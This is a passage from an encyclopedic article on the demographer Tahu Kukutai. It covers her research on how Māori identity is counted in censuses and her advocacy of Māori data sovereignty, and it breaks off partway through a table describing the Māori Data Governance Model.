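# Tahu Kukutai, demographer and Māori data sovereignty scholar

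## Tribal affiliations, education and doctoral research

Tahu Kukutai is a New Zealand demographer and Professor of Demography at Te Ngira, the University of Waikato's Institute for Population Research. She studies how the Māori population changes and how governments decide who belongs in it. She is also a leading advocate of Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples hold inherent rights over data about them, their knowledge and their territories. Royal Society Te Apārangi called her research in both fields world-leading when it announced her award (*2025 Te Rangi Hiroa Medal*, 2025). Kukutai (2011) explains in *Māori Demography in Aotearoa New Zealand* that officials need a census count of Māori descent to work out electoral representation, and that tribal bodies that have settled historical claims with the government need figures on their own members to plan for them.

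A few Māori terms recur throughout her work. An iwi is a Māori tribe or people, usually made up of several hapū, which are kin groups that each descend from a common ancestor. People belong to both through whakapapa, which means genealogy and the web of relationships it records. Whakapapa is also a verb meaning to trace descent, as in "to whakapapa to a hapū". A taonga is something treasured that its holders have a duty to protect. Land and language are examples, and Kukutai applies the word to data. Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the Māori text of the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The Waitangi Tribunal inquires into claims that the Crown has breached the treaty.

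### Her affiliations

Kukutai began her written evidence to the tribunal in December 2025 by stating her descent: "I whakapapa to Ngāti Tiipa, Ngāti Māhanga, Ngāti Kinohaku, and Te Aupōuri" (Kukutai, 2025, *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai*). *The People Involved*, a page of profiles from Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network she helped to found, lists the same four affiliations.

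Between 2013 and 2025, Kukutai went from naming larger tribal groupings to naming the hapū within them. In *Maori Quant Analysts* (2013), a blog profile partly in her own words, she gave her affiliations as Waikato, Ngāti Maniapoto and Te Aupōuri. The organisers of a public forum listed the same three in Rotary Forum's *Dr Tahu Kukutai* (2016). Ngāti Tiipa and Ngāti Māhanga, which appear in the newer list, are hapū of Waikato. Ngāti Kinohaku is a hapū of Ngāti Maniapoto, as Kukutai told Dale Husband in a 2015 interview for the online magazine *E-Tangata*. Te Aupōuri, an iwi of the far north, is on both the older and newer lists.

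The state tends to settle on the larger names. New Zealand Parliament's *Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act 1995*, for instance, contains the Crown's apology to Waikato as a whole. The Royal Society lists a fifth affiliation, Ngāti Ngawaero, which Kukutai did not include in her tribunal evidence. The difference need not be an error, since a person can trace descent along many lines and may not name them all every time.

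### From journalism to demography

Kukutai first trained as a journalist. She told Husband that she took a television course at the polytechnic in Tauranga and was about to start an internship with the national broadcaster, TVNZ, when it dropped the scheme. She instead took a Māori journalism course at Waiariki Polytechnic in Rotorua. Her first job was at the *Auckland Star*, an afternoon newspaper that closed a couple of years after she left. Later she worked for Mana Māori Media, where she interviewed Alex Haley, the American author of *Roots*, and the South African anti-apartheid campaigner Donald Woods.

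Kukutai described herself as "a hopeless journalist" who disliked asking intrusive questions and always wanted to write more than a couple of paragraphs. She also remembered Pākehā editors (New Zealanders of British or European descent) rewriting stories to fit a narrow idea of what Māori news was. Her 2011 article similarly argues that officials frame Māori at every stage of producing a statistic, from the wording on the form to the press release, though she does not draw the connection herself.

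After a period in England, she enrolled at the University of Waikato to study history. She studied mostly medieval history at first, and says she once knew "an awful lot about monastic orders". She then moved on to New Zealand history and later tutored in it. A paper in population studies led her into demography, after Professor Ian Pool persuaded her to stay for a master's degree in the subject.

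Pool founded Waikato's Population Studies Centre in 1980 and directed it until 2004. Kukutai calls him the father of demography in New Zealand. He trained many Māori students, but public agencies tended to hire them straight after their master's degrees, and few went on to a doctorate. In 2015 Kukutai thought she was probably the only Māori demographer working in a university.

She completed her master's and, with Pool and the demographer Janet Sceats, wrote a 2002 report on the population of the central North Island iwi for the Crown Forestry Rental Trust. Five American universities, including Stanford, then accepted her for doctoral study. She went to Stanford, where she earned a second master's degree, in sociology, before her PhD.

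Kukutai already held an honours degree and a master's from Waikato when she returned there after her Stanford doctorate. Short biographies that go straight from the doctorate to the Waikato post can make it seem that she first arrived there after 2010. In her tribunal evidence she said she had 25 years' experience of population research, which means she began in about 2000, a decade before her thesis.

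### Ethnicity and ancestry

The thesis grew out of a question Pool asked in a 1963 article, "When is a Maori a 'Maori'?" As Kukutai explains, New Zealand officials then defined Māori by "degree of blood", with census wording such as "half or more Maori blood". The Hunn Report of 1961, a government review of Māori affairs, documented how inconsistently agencies applied such rules and proposed raising the threshold in steps so that fewer people could benefit from public policy. Pool objected that blood fractions came from a false idea of biologically distinct races and bore little relation to how Māori saw themselves. He argued that some people felt they were Māori and others that they were Pākehā, whatever their exact descent, and he wanted statisticians to ask people how they identified.

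Ethnicity, in this sense, is the group a person identifies with. In an article written while she was at Stanford, Kukutai (2004) described an ethnic group as generally a cultural group with a common history, whose roots may be geographical, religious, ancestral or cultural. Ancestry is narrower because it concerns only descent, and a person can report Māori ancestors without identifying as Māori. Since 1991 the New Zealand census has had separate questions on ethnicity, Māori descent and iwi, so the same family can be classified in several ways.

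Suppose three cousins, Aroha, Ben and Claire, share a Māori grandmother, and all three answer yes to the question on Māori descent on the 2006 form.

- Aroha gives Māori as her only ethnic group and names her iwi.
- Ben gives two ethnic groups, Māori and New Zealand European.
- Claire gives New Zealand European alone.

A statistician who counts Māori by ancestry includes Aroha, Ben and Claire, but one who counts by ethnicity, as is usual in New Zealand policy work, leaves Claire out. In 2006, 643,977 people reported Māori ancestry, and 522,577 of them, just over 80%, also identified as Māori by ethnicity. The other 121,000 or so, like Claire, did not.

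### *The thin brown line*

Pool's proposal covered who should decide whether someone is Māori, but not what a researcher can infer from the answer about that person's life. In *The thin brown line*, Kukutai (2010) asked whether strong ties to Māori identity bring greater socio-economic disadvantage. Her primary adviser was C. Matthew Snipp, a sociologist who had written a book on American Indians in the United States, and Chris Cunningham and Monica McDermott also advised her. She combined historical analysis with statistics from the 1996, 2001 and 2006 censuses and from a survey that followed the same Māori households over several years.

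For the census part, Kukutai arranged people along a spectrum, from a "core" who were Māori by ancestry, iwi and exclusive ethnicity, like Aroha, to a "periphery" who were Māori by ancestry alone, like Claire. Ben falls between them. If Aroha had left the iwi question blank, she would have dropped out of the core but still counted as Māori by ethnicity. Kukutai used these groups to go beyond a plain Māori/Pākehā comparison, and she did not claim that anyone lives as a member of the "core".

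In all three censuses, the core was the most disadvantaged group across a wide range of socio-economic indicators, and the periphery the least. The groups also differed markedly in how many people spoke Māori and how many had a Māori partner. Kukutai tested whether location explained these differences, since people in the core might live where there were more Māori speakers and fewer good jobs. She sorted local authority areas into three bands, with Māori making up under 10%, 10 to 19.9%, or 20% or more of the population, and compared the groups within each band. The differences in language and partnering remained.

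Earlier researchers, and Kukutai in her own 2004 article, had already noticed that the people most strongly identified as Māori seemed to fare worst. The survey let her ask what it was about being Māori that went with the disadvantage. Massey University began the study, Te Hoe Nuku Roa, in 1995, and developed it with Statistics New Zealand. The first cohort had 950 people in 461 households across Auckland, Gisborne, Manawatu and Wellington, and a household qualified if at least one permanent member had Māori ancestry. Interviewers asked about land, language, schooling, work and much else, and also which identity best described the respondent. Kukutai collapsed the answers to that last question into three labels. These are some of the percentages for the first wave that Kukutai published in 2011:

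| First wave, % of each group | Māori | Māori/Other | New Zealander or Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows name of hapū | 63.7 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| Knows three generations of genealogy | 34.2 | 32.6 | 30.7 |
| Has a financial interest in Māori land | 64.2 | 46.7 | 45.3 |
| Contacts are mainly Māori | 65.0 | 50.4 | 31.4 |
| Speaks Māori well or very well | 49.9 | 38.9 | 23.1 |
| Has a secondary qualification | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.4 |
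| Employed | 55.4 | 51.5 | 69.3 |
| Owns a home | 38.9 | 36.5 | 60.1 |

The label is associated with most of the cultural ties, as Pool would have expected, but it has almost no association with knowledge of genealogy. People who called themselves New Zealanders were nearly as likely to know three generations of their genealogy as people who called themselves Māori. In the last three rows, the group with the mixed label had the lowest rates of employment and home ownership, slightly below those who chose Māori alone, so the results do not follow the steady gradient seen in the census. The difference in qualifications was not statistically significant. Kukutai calls the links between label and socio-economic position "modest". By the third wave, only the difference in qualifications was significant, with 39.4% of the Māori group holding a qualification, compared with 57.1% of the mixed group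 and 55.4% of the New Zealanders.

People also changed their answers over time, which led her to treat identifying as Māori as fluid and dependent on circumstances, and not as a fixed trait. The published counts fit that view. Between the second and third waves the sample shrank from 452 to 422, yet the number choosing Māori rose from 229 to 238. (Some of that could be people who missed a wave and came back.)

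Kukutai then used regressions to test how outcomes such as holding a secondary qualification varied with respondents' preferred label and their specific ties to Māori identity, controlling for demographics. The coefficient on the label therefore measures the difference that remains between people with the same ties. In general, the label predicted less than the ties did. Growing up in a Māori-speaking household before the 1970s was associated with much worse socio-economic outcomes, but other ties, such as speaking Māori well, were associated with no difference or with better outcomes.

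The survey measured parts of Māori identity separately, and only some of them were associated with disadvantage. Taken alone, the core and periphery pattern in the census suggests that the more Māori a person is, the poorer they are likely to be. But two people who speak Māori would give the same answer on a census form even if one grew up speaking it at home in the 1950s and the other learned it well as an adult. Kukutai kept Pool's principle that people should define their own identity, but concluded that researchers cannot rely on self-reported ethnicity alone to explain how people's lives turn out.

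### Limits on what the thesis can show about cause

None of this establishes that a tie to Māori identity causes disadvantage. The census records a person's identity and circumstances at the same time, so either could influence the other. Suppose Ben earns a degree, moves cities and at the next census gives only New Zealand European as his ethnicity. The periphery gains a graduate from the people who identify as Māori, and the gap between core and periphery widens although nobody has become poorer. Kukutai's own evidence that identification is fluid makes this plausible. Comparing people within three broad bands of local authorities is also a fairly coarse control, because two districts in the same band can have very different job markets.

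The survey is stronger on timing, because a childhood home comes before an adult's qualifications. But Māori-speaking households before the 1970s may have differed from others in income, location or access to schools, and a regression can only adjust for what the interviewers recorded. The survey initially covered four regions, and the sample in Kukutai's published tables fell from 656 people to 422. She noted that these losses seemed to reduce the socio-economic differences among those who stayed.

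She was also wary of how others might use such findings. She complains that readers of much research on ethnic "gaps" take a statistical difference as proof of something wrong with Māori families or culture, and pay little attention to unequal institutions past and present. Researchers comparing labels and ties can easily miss discrimination as a possible explanation. In a later policy briefing, Greaves summarised research in which the people who identified most strongly as Māori were also more likely to experience discrimination or poor social outcomes. If employers or landlords treat people worse the more visibly Māori they are, a strong tie to Māori identity would be associated with disadvantage even though the tie itself did no harm.

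## Demographic research at the University of Waikato

### Her posts and the institute's names

Kukutai returned to Waikato before she finished her Stanford thesis. By December 2007 she was a senior research fellow at the Population Studies Centre, which Ian Pool had founded, and she still held that rank in 2013. She was an associate professor by 2016 and a full professor by 2017.

Kukutai works at Te Ngira, an institute originally called the National Institute of Demographic and Economic Analysis (NIDEA). According to Te Ngira's history, researchers at the Population Studies Centre set up the larger institute with the Waikato Management School and Motu, an economic research trust in Wellington. The centre is now the institute's directorate. Kukutai was giving NIDEA as her affiliation by 2011, and the institute took its current name some time between 2018 and 2025. Community Research's profile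 *Professor Tahu Kukutai*, which mentions her place on a panel about the 2018 census, still lists her at NIDEA. Her *Expert perspective*, which the Royal Society published in November 2025, lists her at Te Ngira.

At the institute she leads a programme called Te Para One e Tū Mai Nei, subtitled "Māori and indigenous futures". *Maori Quant Analysts* lists the programme's work up to 2013, including a report on young Māori who use mental health and addiction services and a project to measure the wellbeing of Māori in Auckland.

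### Who counts as Māori

In *The Problem of Defining an Ethnic Group for Public Policy*, a 2004 article she wrote as a doctoral student, Kukutai asked how officials should define Māori and which Māori should benefit from targeted programmes. The government was then reviewing many such programmes, which critics said relied on imprecise ethnic data and helped people who were not poor.

There were several competing ways to define who belonged to an ethnic minority. The blood rule that Pool had criticised stayed in New Zealand law until 1974, though nobody had to prove their fraction of Māori blood. Hawaii still required 50% Hawaiian blood for homestead leases, and some applicants had to reconstruct a family tree from affidavits. DNA tests could be more precise, but a genetic marker may have little to do with whether someone lives as a member of a minority. Researchers at Massey University had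 proposed scoring people on seven cultural indicators, with the Māori language weighted most heavily. This requires someone to decide how much each indicator contributes to being Māori, and Kukutai pointed out that a person can identify strongly as Māori without speaking the language.

Most statutes used descent, while official statistics used ethnicity. Tribes asked applicants to their registers for more detail, usually the hapū and marae (communal meeting grounds) of the applicants' parents and grandparents. Kukutai used the 2001 census to compare the populations that different rules produce. The last column below shows how the rules apply to the cousins Aroha, Ben and Claire, and to Dan, who has no Māori ancestor but grew up in a Māori family and identifies as Māori.

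| Rule | People in 2001 | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Māori descent | 604,113 | Aroha, Ben, Claire |
| Māori ethnicity | 526,281 | Aroha, Ben, Dan |
| Descent and ethnicity | 487,317 | Aroha, Ben |
| Descent, ethnicity and a named iwi | 399,941 | Aroha, and Ben if he names an iwi |

Kukutai recommended using descent and ethnicity together to define who is Māori, in law as well as statistics. Claire would be classified as a New Zealander of Māori ancestry, and Dan would fall outside the Māori population because he has no whakapapa claim. Her main reason was that this matched the usual view among Māori, that a person must both descend from Māori and identify as Māori. Census data supported her approach, since 93% of people who gave Māori as an ethnicity also reported Māori descent. Only 5,322 people, like Dan, gave Māori as an ethnicity but said they had no Māori ancestor. Another 33,642 did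 not know or gave no usable answer, and the size of the population under her rule would depend a good deal on how officials classified them. Requiring descent also guards against people who claim to be Māori for gain, although she thought there was little to gain.

Kukutai considered the strictest rule, which also requires a named iwi, but decided against it. It would shrink any budget calculated from the count and leave out people whose families lost touch with their iwi when Māori moved to the cities after the Second World War. She doubted that officials should exclude people from the Māori population because of that history.

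To examine who should benefit, Kukutai used a 1995 national survey of 3,017 women aged 20 to 59. Interviewers had asked women who gave more than one ethnic group which was their main one, so she could separate 314 women who gave only Māori from 67 who were mainly Māori and 77 who were mainly European. She left out 39 who named no main group. The first two groups looked similar. Among women who gave only Māori, 46.5% had no qualification, compared with 41.8% of the mainly Māori women and 24.7% of the mainly European women. Of the women with partners, more than half in each of the first two groups had a Māori partner, compared with about a tenth of the mainly European women.

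Kukutai then modelled income, adjusting for age, education, work, marriage, dependent children and the Māori share of the local population. The odds of earning more than $20,000 a year, rather than less than $10,000, were 57% lower for women oriented towards Māori identity than for those oriented towards European identity. The odds of a middling income did not differ significantly. Marriage and employment predicted income much more strongly than identity did. Kukutai called the results suggestive, because the survey covered only women and recorded income in bands.

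She concluded that programmes meant to reduce disadvantage should target people who identify strongly as Māori, and that official forms should ask for a main ethnicity. The usual split between "sole" and "mixed" Māori would put the mainly Māori women in the wrong group. But strong identity is only a proxy for need, and a poor woman who identifies mainly as European would miss out. The findings on self-chosen labels in Kukutai's later thesis are another reason for caution. Her argument about need also doesn't apply to treaty rights, which come from agreements with the Crown and belong to well-off Māori too.

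Ethnic self-identification is difficult to apply to children because a parent usually fills in the form, so whether a child is counted as Māori may depend on the parent's answer. In *White Mothers, Brown Children*, Kukutai (2007) compared how Māori and European mothers in New Zealand identified their Māori-European children. European mothers were just as likely as Māori mothers to identify their child as Māori, either alone or in combination with another group, although researchers had often assumed that the minority parent passes on the minority identity. Kukutai tested whether the mothers' choices could be explained by their ethnic awareness or by gendered inheritance, the idea that ethnicity passes differently through mothers and fathers, but neither predicted the choices satisfactorily.

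### How states classify people

Governments choose ethnic categories for their own reasons. In the report on New Zealand's 1906 census, as Kukutai recounts, a senior official in Native Affairs proposed using the number of "half-castes" to judge whether the European population was absorbing the Māori. Most research on how governments classify people by ethnicity had dealt with one country at a time. Kukutai and Victor Thompson, a sociologist at Rider University in the United States, wanted to see whether there were patterns across countries. They began a project called Ethnicity Counts? with a three-year grant from the Marsden Fund, New Zealand's main fund for investigator-led research.

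Kukutai and Thompson collected census forms from more than 200 countries for three ten-year rounds between 1985 and 2014. *Ethnic classification in the national census, 1985‐2012* describes how they coded the forms. They counted a question as ethnic if it asked about ethnicity, race, ancestry, tribe, indigeneity, language or a similar term. "Nationality" means citizenship in France but often means ethnic origin in eastern Europe, so they included it only where the form clearly meant ethnic origin. They also recorded how many ethnic questions each form had and how many categories it offered.

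In the 1990 census round, 93% of countries in Oceania asked an ethnic question, compared with 58% in Europe. By the last round, the European share had risen to 83%, and more than three-quarters of census-taking countries in Africa and Asia asked one. Questions about race were mostly confined to former slaveholding societies in the Americas and some US territories in the Pacific. These early results came from a database that still lacked 30% of the forms for the first round, so missing forms could explain some of the apparent rise. In *From colonial categories to local culture*, Kukutai and Broman (2015) followed 24 countries and areas of Oceania over a longer period, from 1965, and found a move away from biological categories.

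To explain why states differed, Kukutai and Thompson (2015), in *'Inside Out'*, compared 151 countries in the 2000 census round. They modelled whether each state asked about ethnicity and whether it listed particular groups. Their domestic predictors were relations between ethnic groups, immigration, the date of independence and national wealth. They expected states that became independent after 1965 to be more willing to recognise ethnic differences, because those states emerged when international human rights agreements were spreading. They also measured how far each state was integrated into international organisations and agreements. Both domestic conditions and international ties mattered, which is evidence against treating every census as the product of national history alone. But a comparison within a single round cannot show what would happen if a country's ties changed. Kukutai and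 Thompson also did not measure governments' motives, and a state may list a minority either to protect it or to discriminate against it.

*Indigenising the National Census?* (Mullane-Ronaki, 2017), a master's thesis that Kukutai supervised, describes a dispute over the census in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. In 2003, President Jacques Chirac objected that questions on community and tribe were contrary to the French constitution, and the government dropped them. Kanak parties and unions protested that without the figures the Indigenous Kanak people could not monitor their own numbers. The questions returned in 2009.

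By the project's figures, only 45% of census-taking countries with Indigenous peoples identified them in the 2010 round. Mullane-Ronaki's coding rules explain what "identified" means. A country qualified if its form had any one of the following:

- a direct question about Indigenous status, such as Venezuela's in 2001, which asked whether people belonged to an Indigenous group
- a question about tribe
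- the name of an Indigenous people as an answer or example, as with "Māori" in New Zealand's ethnicity question
- a question about Indigenous languages, such as Mexico's in 2000

This test is lenient, because Mexico would pass even though a language question would not record Mexicans who no longer spoke an Indigenous language.

The percentage also depends on which countries are counted as having Indigenous peoples. United Nations publications often give the number as 90. Mullane-Ronaki listed 150 countries and territories, using self-identification and a history of severe disruption or exploitation as her criteria, and so included Spain for the Basques and Senegal for the Serer. Of these, 125 took a census in the 2010 round, and she had the forms for 113. A shorter list could give quite a different percentage. Peters (2011) had nevertheless reached a similar conclusion in *Still Invisible*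 from the latest census forms of 231 countries and regions, few of which enumerated Indigenous peoples.

Kukutai and Walter (2015), in *Recognition and indigenizing official statistics*, argue that misrecognition is a more pressing problem this century than omission from official statistics. Misrecognition occurs when a statistical office counts Indigenous peoples but uses categories that fit poorly with their own ideas of identity and wellbeing.

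### Why women outnumber men in tribal counts

New Zealand does ask people about their iwi, but the resulting counts can change in strange ways. Between 1996 and 2001, the count for Ngāti Kahungunu ki te Wairoa rose from 3,465 to 14,661, a larger increase than any birth rate could produce. Over the same period, the number of people the census agency classified as Ngāti Kahungunu with no region specified fell by more than 15,000, so much of the growth probably came from moving people between categories.

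Kukutai and Moana Rarere, a fellow demographer at Waikato, followed birth cohorts to separate changes of identification from births and deaths. For example, nobody born later can join the cohort of iwi members born between 1967 and 1971, and there is no Māori homeland overseas from which new members could migrate. Death and emigration should therefore shrink the cohort from one census to the next, and if it grows, people must have started to name the iwi. *Tracking Patterns of Tribal Identification in the New Zealand Census* applied this reasoning to four iwi between 1991 and 2006 and found that most cohorts grew, with especially large gains among children, the middle-aged and women.

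Kukutai and Rarere (2017), in *Iwi Sex Ratios in the New Zealand Population Census*, took up the surplus of women. These are their figures for males per 100 females:

| | 1991 | 2001 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 97 | 95 | 95 |
| Māori by ethnicity | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| People who named an iwi | 96 | 91 | 89 |
| Median iwi | 94 | 87 | 85 |

The imbalance was greatest between the ages of 25 and 44. In 2013 there were only 77 men per 100 women among people of that age who named an iwi, and 71 among those who named Ngāti Tūwharetoa. Among children under 15, boys outnumbered girls, as they do at birth, so parents were evidently naming an iwi for sons and daughters alike. The gap opens at about the age when people start to fill in their own forms. Between 2001 and 2006, for example, the number of Ngāi Tahu men born in 1982–86 fell by 10.6%, while the number of women rose by nearly 2%.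 Among people born in 1967–71, the number of women naming Waikato grew by 41% between 1996 and 2001, and the number of men by 28%.

Kukutai and Rarere considered several demographic explanations for the missing men. Emigration does not obviously account for those aged 30 to 54. Most Māori living abroad are in Australia, where the 2011 census counted more women than men among New Zealand-born Māori of those ages, although Māori women there may also be more likely to report their ancestry. Census-takers miss more men than women, but the difference was small for the whole population (2.6% against 2.1%), and there was no breakdown for Māori men of working age. Men also die younger, but death rates would have to vary implausibly between iwi to produce such different sex ratios.

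All of these causes would also remove men from the general Māori count, so they do not fully explain why men were scarcer among people who named an iwi. In 2013, that group had 77 men per 100 women at ages 25 to 44, compared with 83 in the general Māori count. Kukutai and Rarere attribute the difference to an "identification gap", in which women are more willing than men to state an iwi.

Kukutai and Rarere linked the gap to women's role in passing on Māori culture, and looked for signs of this in Te Kupenga, a 2013 government survey of about 5,500 Māori adults. Women were more likely to know every part of their pepeha, the formal statement of tribal identity that names things such as a person's mountain and river (43.8%, against 36.7% of men). More women had discussed or explored their whakapapa in the past year, and at ages 25 to 34 about 30% of women spoke Māori at least fairly well, compared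 with 19% of men. These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. The gap in knowing one's iwi was much smaller (90.2% of women, against 87.6% of men), so it is unclear whether men know less about their iwi or just write less on the form. Kukutai and Rarere also couldn't tell whether women become more engaged when they have children or whether the women in their twenties and thirties belonged to a generation shaped by the Māori-language preschool movement.

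The distinction has practical consequences for an iwi. If men are missing from its own register as well as from the census, its leaders may need to find out why those men have lost touch. If the register is balanced, a census profile dominated by women will tend to overstate how well educated the iwi's members are. Registers might well be more balanced than the census, since mothers and grandmothers often sign up the rest of the family.

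### Rebuilding past populations

Kukutai's historical work starts from the view that today's population is the product of past births, deaths and migration. In *Expert perspective* she gives median ages of 27 for Māori and 42 for Pākehā, and traces the difference to when, and how sharply, mortality and fertility fell in each population. Demographers studying the 19th century, when the Māori population was shrinking, have relied mostly on colonial censuses, which were of poor quality. Many iwi suspected the count was a prelude to taxation or conscription, and enumerators found tribes linked with the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement, especially unwilling to take part.

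*Counting our Tūpuna* ("counting our ancestors"), which also had Marsden funding, used data about individuals instead of official totals. Kukutai undertook it with her own hapū, Ngāti Tiipa, whose home is where the Waikato River meets the Tasman Sea. It aimed to reconstruct the hapū's population from about 1750 to 1900. Kukutai told Royal Society Te Apārangi that the whānau (extended family) gathered and brought home records relevant to their whakapapa, then built their own database from them. The project also included a digital archive, and deciding who may see and use such records is a question of data sovereignty.

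The general technique, which historical demographers call family reconstitution, is much older than this project. Suppose a baptism register for 1846 lists a girl named Mere, a court record of 1868 names a Mere among the owners of a block of land, and a family's whakapapa includes a Mere with five children. The researcher first has to decide whether the three records refer to the same woman, using relatives' names, places and descendants' knowledge. If the records match, the researcher merges them into one entry and connects Mere to her parents and children.

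The researcher then estimates the missing dates. If the whakapapa gives no birth date for Mere's mother, the baptism provides a rough one, because a woman with a baby in 1846 was probably born between about 1800 and 1830. Once everyone has at least an approximate birth and death date, the researcher can count who was alive in a given year and estimate how many children women had or how long people lived. The earliest generations have no written records, so their dates are based on whakapapa and on assumptions about the length of a generation.

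The gaps are systematic, however, because genealogies tend to record people who left descendants. An infant who died in an epidemic may not appear at all. A simple count of the names would therefore underestimate both the population and its death rate. The researcher has to estimate how many people are missing, for instance by comparing the number of recorded infants with the number expected from the women of childbearing age.

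In November 2024 Royal Society Te Apārangi announced a further Marsden project, led by Kukutai. According to the society's *Who counts?* (2024), her team will combine new statistical methods with the original census records and Māori-language sources to produce the first statistical descriptions of 19th-century Māori communities.

Census errors can be detected by checking whether a population equals the previous count, plus births and arrivals, minus deaths and departures. If enumerators counted 400 people in a district in 1874 and 460 in 1878, but other evidence points to 50 births, 70 deaths and hardly any movement, the second count should have been about 380. Either the enumerators missed people in 1874 or they counted too many in 1878. A letter in Māori about a large gathering in the district during the month of the 1878 count would make the second explanation more likely. A statistical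 model can combine many such clues to estimate a range of plausible populations for each place and year, with a wider range where there is less evidence.

The team plans to share its methods with hapū and iwi through wānanga (gatherings for learning and discussion) and as free, open-source software. The Royal Society puts the low point of the national Māori population at around 40,000 in 1896, a figure from the period of colonial censuses that the team intends to correct. The 2024 announcement only sets out plans, and the society's 2025 account of *Counting our Tūpuna* describes the finished database but does not estimate how many people belonged to Ngāti Tiipa at any date.

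## Māori data sovereignty: networks, books and collaborators

A hapū that builds a database of its ancestors, as Ngāti Tiipa did for *Counting our Tūpuna*, must decide who may see it, where to keep it and what to do when a relative objects. Kukutai argues that Māori should make the same decisions about the far more extensive Māori data that government agencies and companies hold.

### The right and the arrangements

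*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) defines Māori data as any information or knowledge, digital or digitisable, that is about Māori, comes from them or has a connection to them. This includes data on places and environments, so a water test from an ancestral river could be Māori data. A file of hospital admissions could also be Māori data even after an analyst has deleted the ethnicity column, because some of the records still come from Māori patients.

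Māori data sovereignty means the inherent rights and interests of Māori in the collection, ownership and use of Māori data. Māori data governance means the arrangements by which Māori decide how agencies and others collect, store, share and use that data. *The Māori Health Data Governance Model* (Kremer, Crengle and colleagues, 2025), which Kukutai co-wrote, describes sovereignty as the right and governance as the practical framework for exercising it. For example, an iwi could have a right over its members' vaccination records but no say in practice because nobody has agreed who approves requests for them.

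Lawyers and technology companies generally use "data sovereignty" to mean that a country's laws apply to data stored there. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga* gives this definition and adds that American law also reaches data that a US-owned company stores in New Zealand. For Kukutai, authority over Māori data belongs to Māori wherever the server is, but a foreign court order could still override that authority. In a 2022 report with Clark, Culnane and Teague, she wrote that a foreign-owned provider with a local data centre is in many ways like an offshore one. West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, quotes that remark when discussing an agreement between Microsoft and Te Tumu Paeroa, the office of the Māori Trustee.

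### A workshop, a book and two networks

In July 2015 the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia hosted a workshop in Canberra on Indigenous data sovereignty. According to the Lowitja Institute's *Taking Control of Our Data Discussion Paper* (2024), participants discussed what the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples implied for data about First Nations peoples. They also came up with the idea for Maiam nayri Wingara, now the Australian data sovereignty collective.

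The workshop led to a book, *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, which Kukutai edited with John Taylor of the Australian National University and published in 2016. Kukutai and Taylor start from the UN declaration and argue that Indigenous peoples' rights over their data are inherent and inalienable. If that is correct, a government does not gain full authority over iwi data just by collecting it. The book includes their chapter *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples*.

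The declaration's third and fourth articles affirm self-determination and self-government, and Kukutai and her co-authors later argued that a people cannot meaningfully govern itself without control of its own data. West accepts that local courts cannot always enforce such instruments, but values them as minimum standards and a common language for advocates. The book was the first on the subject, but First Nations in Canada had already been asserting ownership, control, access and possession of their data since around the turn of the century.

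Kukutai and Maui Hudson, a Waikato researcher in Indigenous ethics, are founding members of Te Mana Raraunga, which Māori researchers and practitioners formed in 2015, and of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, formed in 2019. The Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* (2021) explains that Te Mana Raraunga advocates for Māori rights and interests in data and for the ethical use of that data. Volunteers run its work programme. In 2018 it published six principles, each of which applies a Māori concept to data. Rangatiratanga, for example, covers control and jurisdiction, and kaitiakitanga covers guardianship. The Health Research Council, New Zealand's main funder of health research, has since written the principles into its policies on Māori health research.

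The alliance works internationally. In 2023 it listed 12 rights in data, divided into two groups. "Data for governance" includes a people's right to use data for its own purposes, and "governance of data" includes the right to know who has had access to it.

### Hudson, Walter and the open data dispute

The alliance, which Kukutai helped to found, is best known for promoting the CARE Principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Hudson and 13 others wrote the 2020 paper that set out the principles. Kukutai was not a co-author.

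CARE responds to an earlier set of principles called FAIR, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A museum that put recordings of tribal songs online with good catalogue entries could satisfy FAIR even if the singers' descendants had never agreed. CARE is intended to complement FAIR, but the two conflict when a community refuses to release data that other researchers want to reuse or check. Hudson, Kukutai, Maggie Walter and others addressed this problem in genomics in a 2020 article in *Nature Reviews Genetics*.

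In the 2023 Model, Kukutai and colleagues oppose open release of records about individual Māori without explicit Māori permission and oversight, except for files that have undergone industry-standard confidentiality treatment. They say non-Māori may still use Māori data under public conditions. New Zealand's policy on publicly funded research also accepts Indigenous data sovereignty as a reason not to publish a dataset. Researchers who rely on open data would lose some access under the Model, but Kukutai and her co-authors do not estimate how much.

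Walter is a sociologist and a Palawa (Tasmanian Aboriginal) woman. She and Kukutai have produced three books together, all with other people:

- *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Policy* (2020), edited with Stephanie Carroll and Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear
- *The Oxford Handbook of Indigenous Sociology* (2023), edited with Angela Gonzales and Robert Henry
- the second edition of *Indigenous Statistics* (2025), written with Chris Andersen and Chelsea Gabel

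Kukutai also uses Walter's term "BADDR data" for data practices that blame Indigenous people, aggregate them misleadingly, decontextualise them, treat them as deficient or restrict their access. One of the Model's examples is a 1996 paper by Gould, who used the census to rank the 16 largest iwi by socio-economic indicators. Ngāi Tahu came first, which he attributed to its long exposure to Europeans. Waikato came near the bottom, which he blamed on its "sullen and resentful isolation" after the Crown confiscated its land. The census figures may have been accurate, but Kukutai and her co-authors object that Gould used them to make a spurious argument about how willingly each iwi had accepted European ways.

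### The Māori Data Governance Model

The Model came out of a 2019 agreement between Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, and the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which represents tribal leaders on data matters. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the trust that carries out the group's work and is separate from Te Mana Raraunga, led the project and published the Model. In 2020 iwi leaders, Māori data experts and senior staff from 16 agencies met to agree on what a model should contain. Māori members of a working group then wrote the Model, while officials looked at how government might carry it out. Kukutai is the first of its seven authors, who include Kirikowhai Mikaere, Donna Cormack and Caleb Moses.

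It has eight pou, or pillars. The table gives examples of what each would require of an agency.

| Pou | What an agency should do |
|---|---|
| Capacities and workforce | Review its data practices and train staff who work with Māori data |
| Infrastructure | Share decisions about data systems with Māori and help fund Māori-run storage |
| Collection | Get explicit support from at least one Māori collective before collecting new Māori data |
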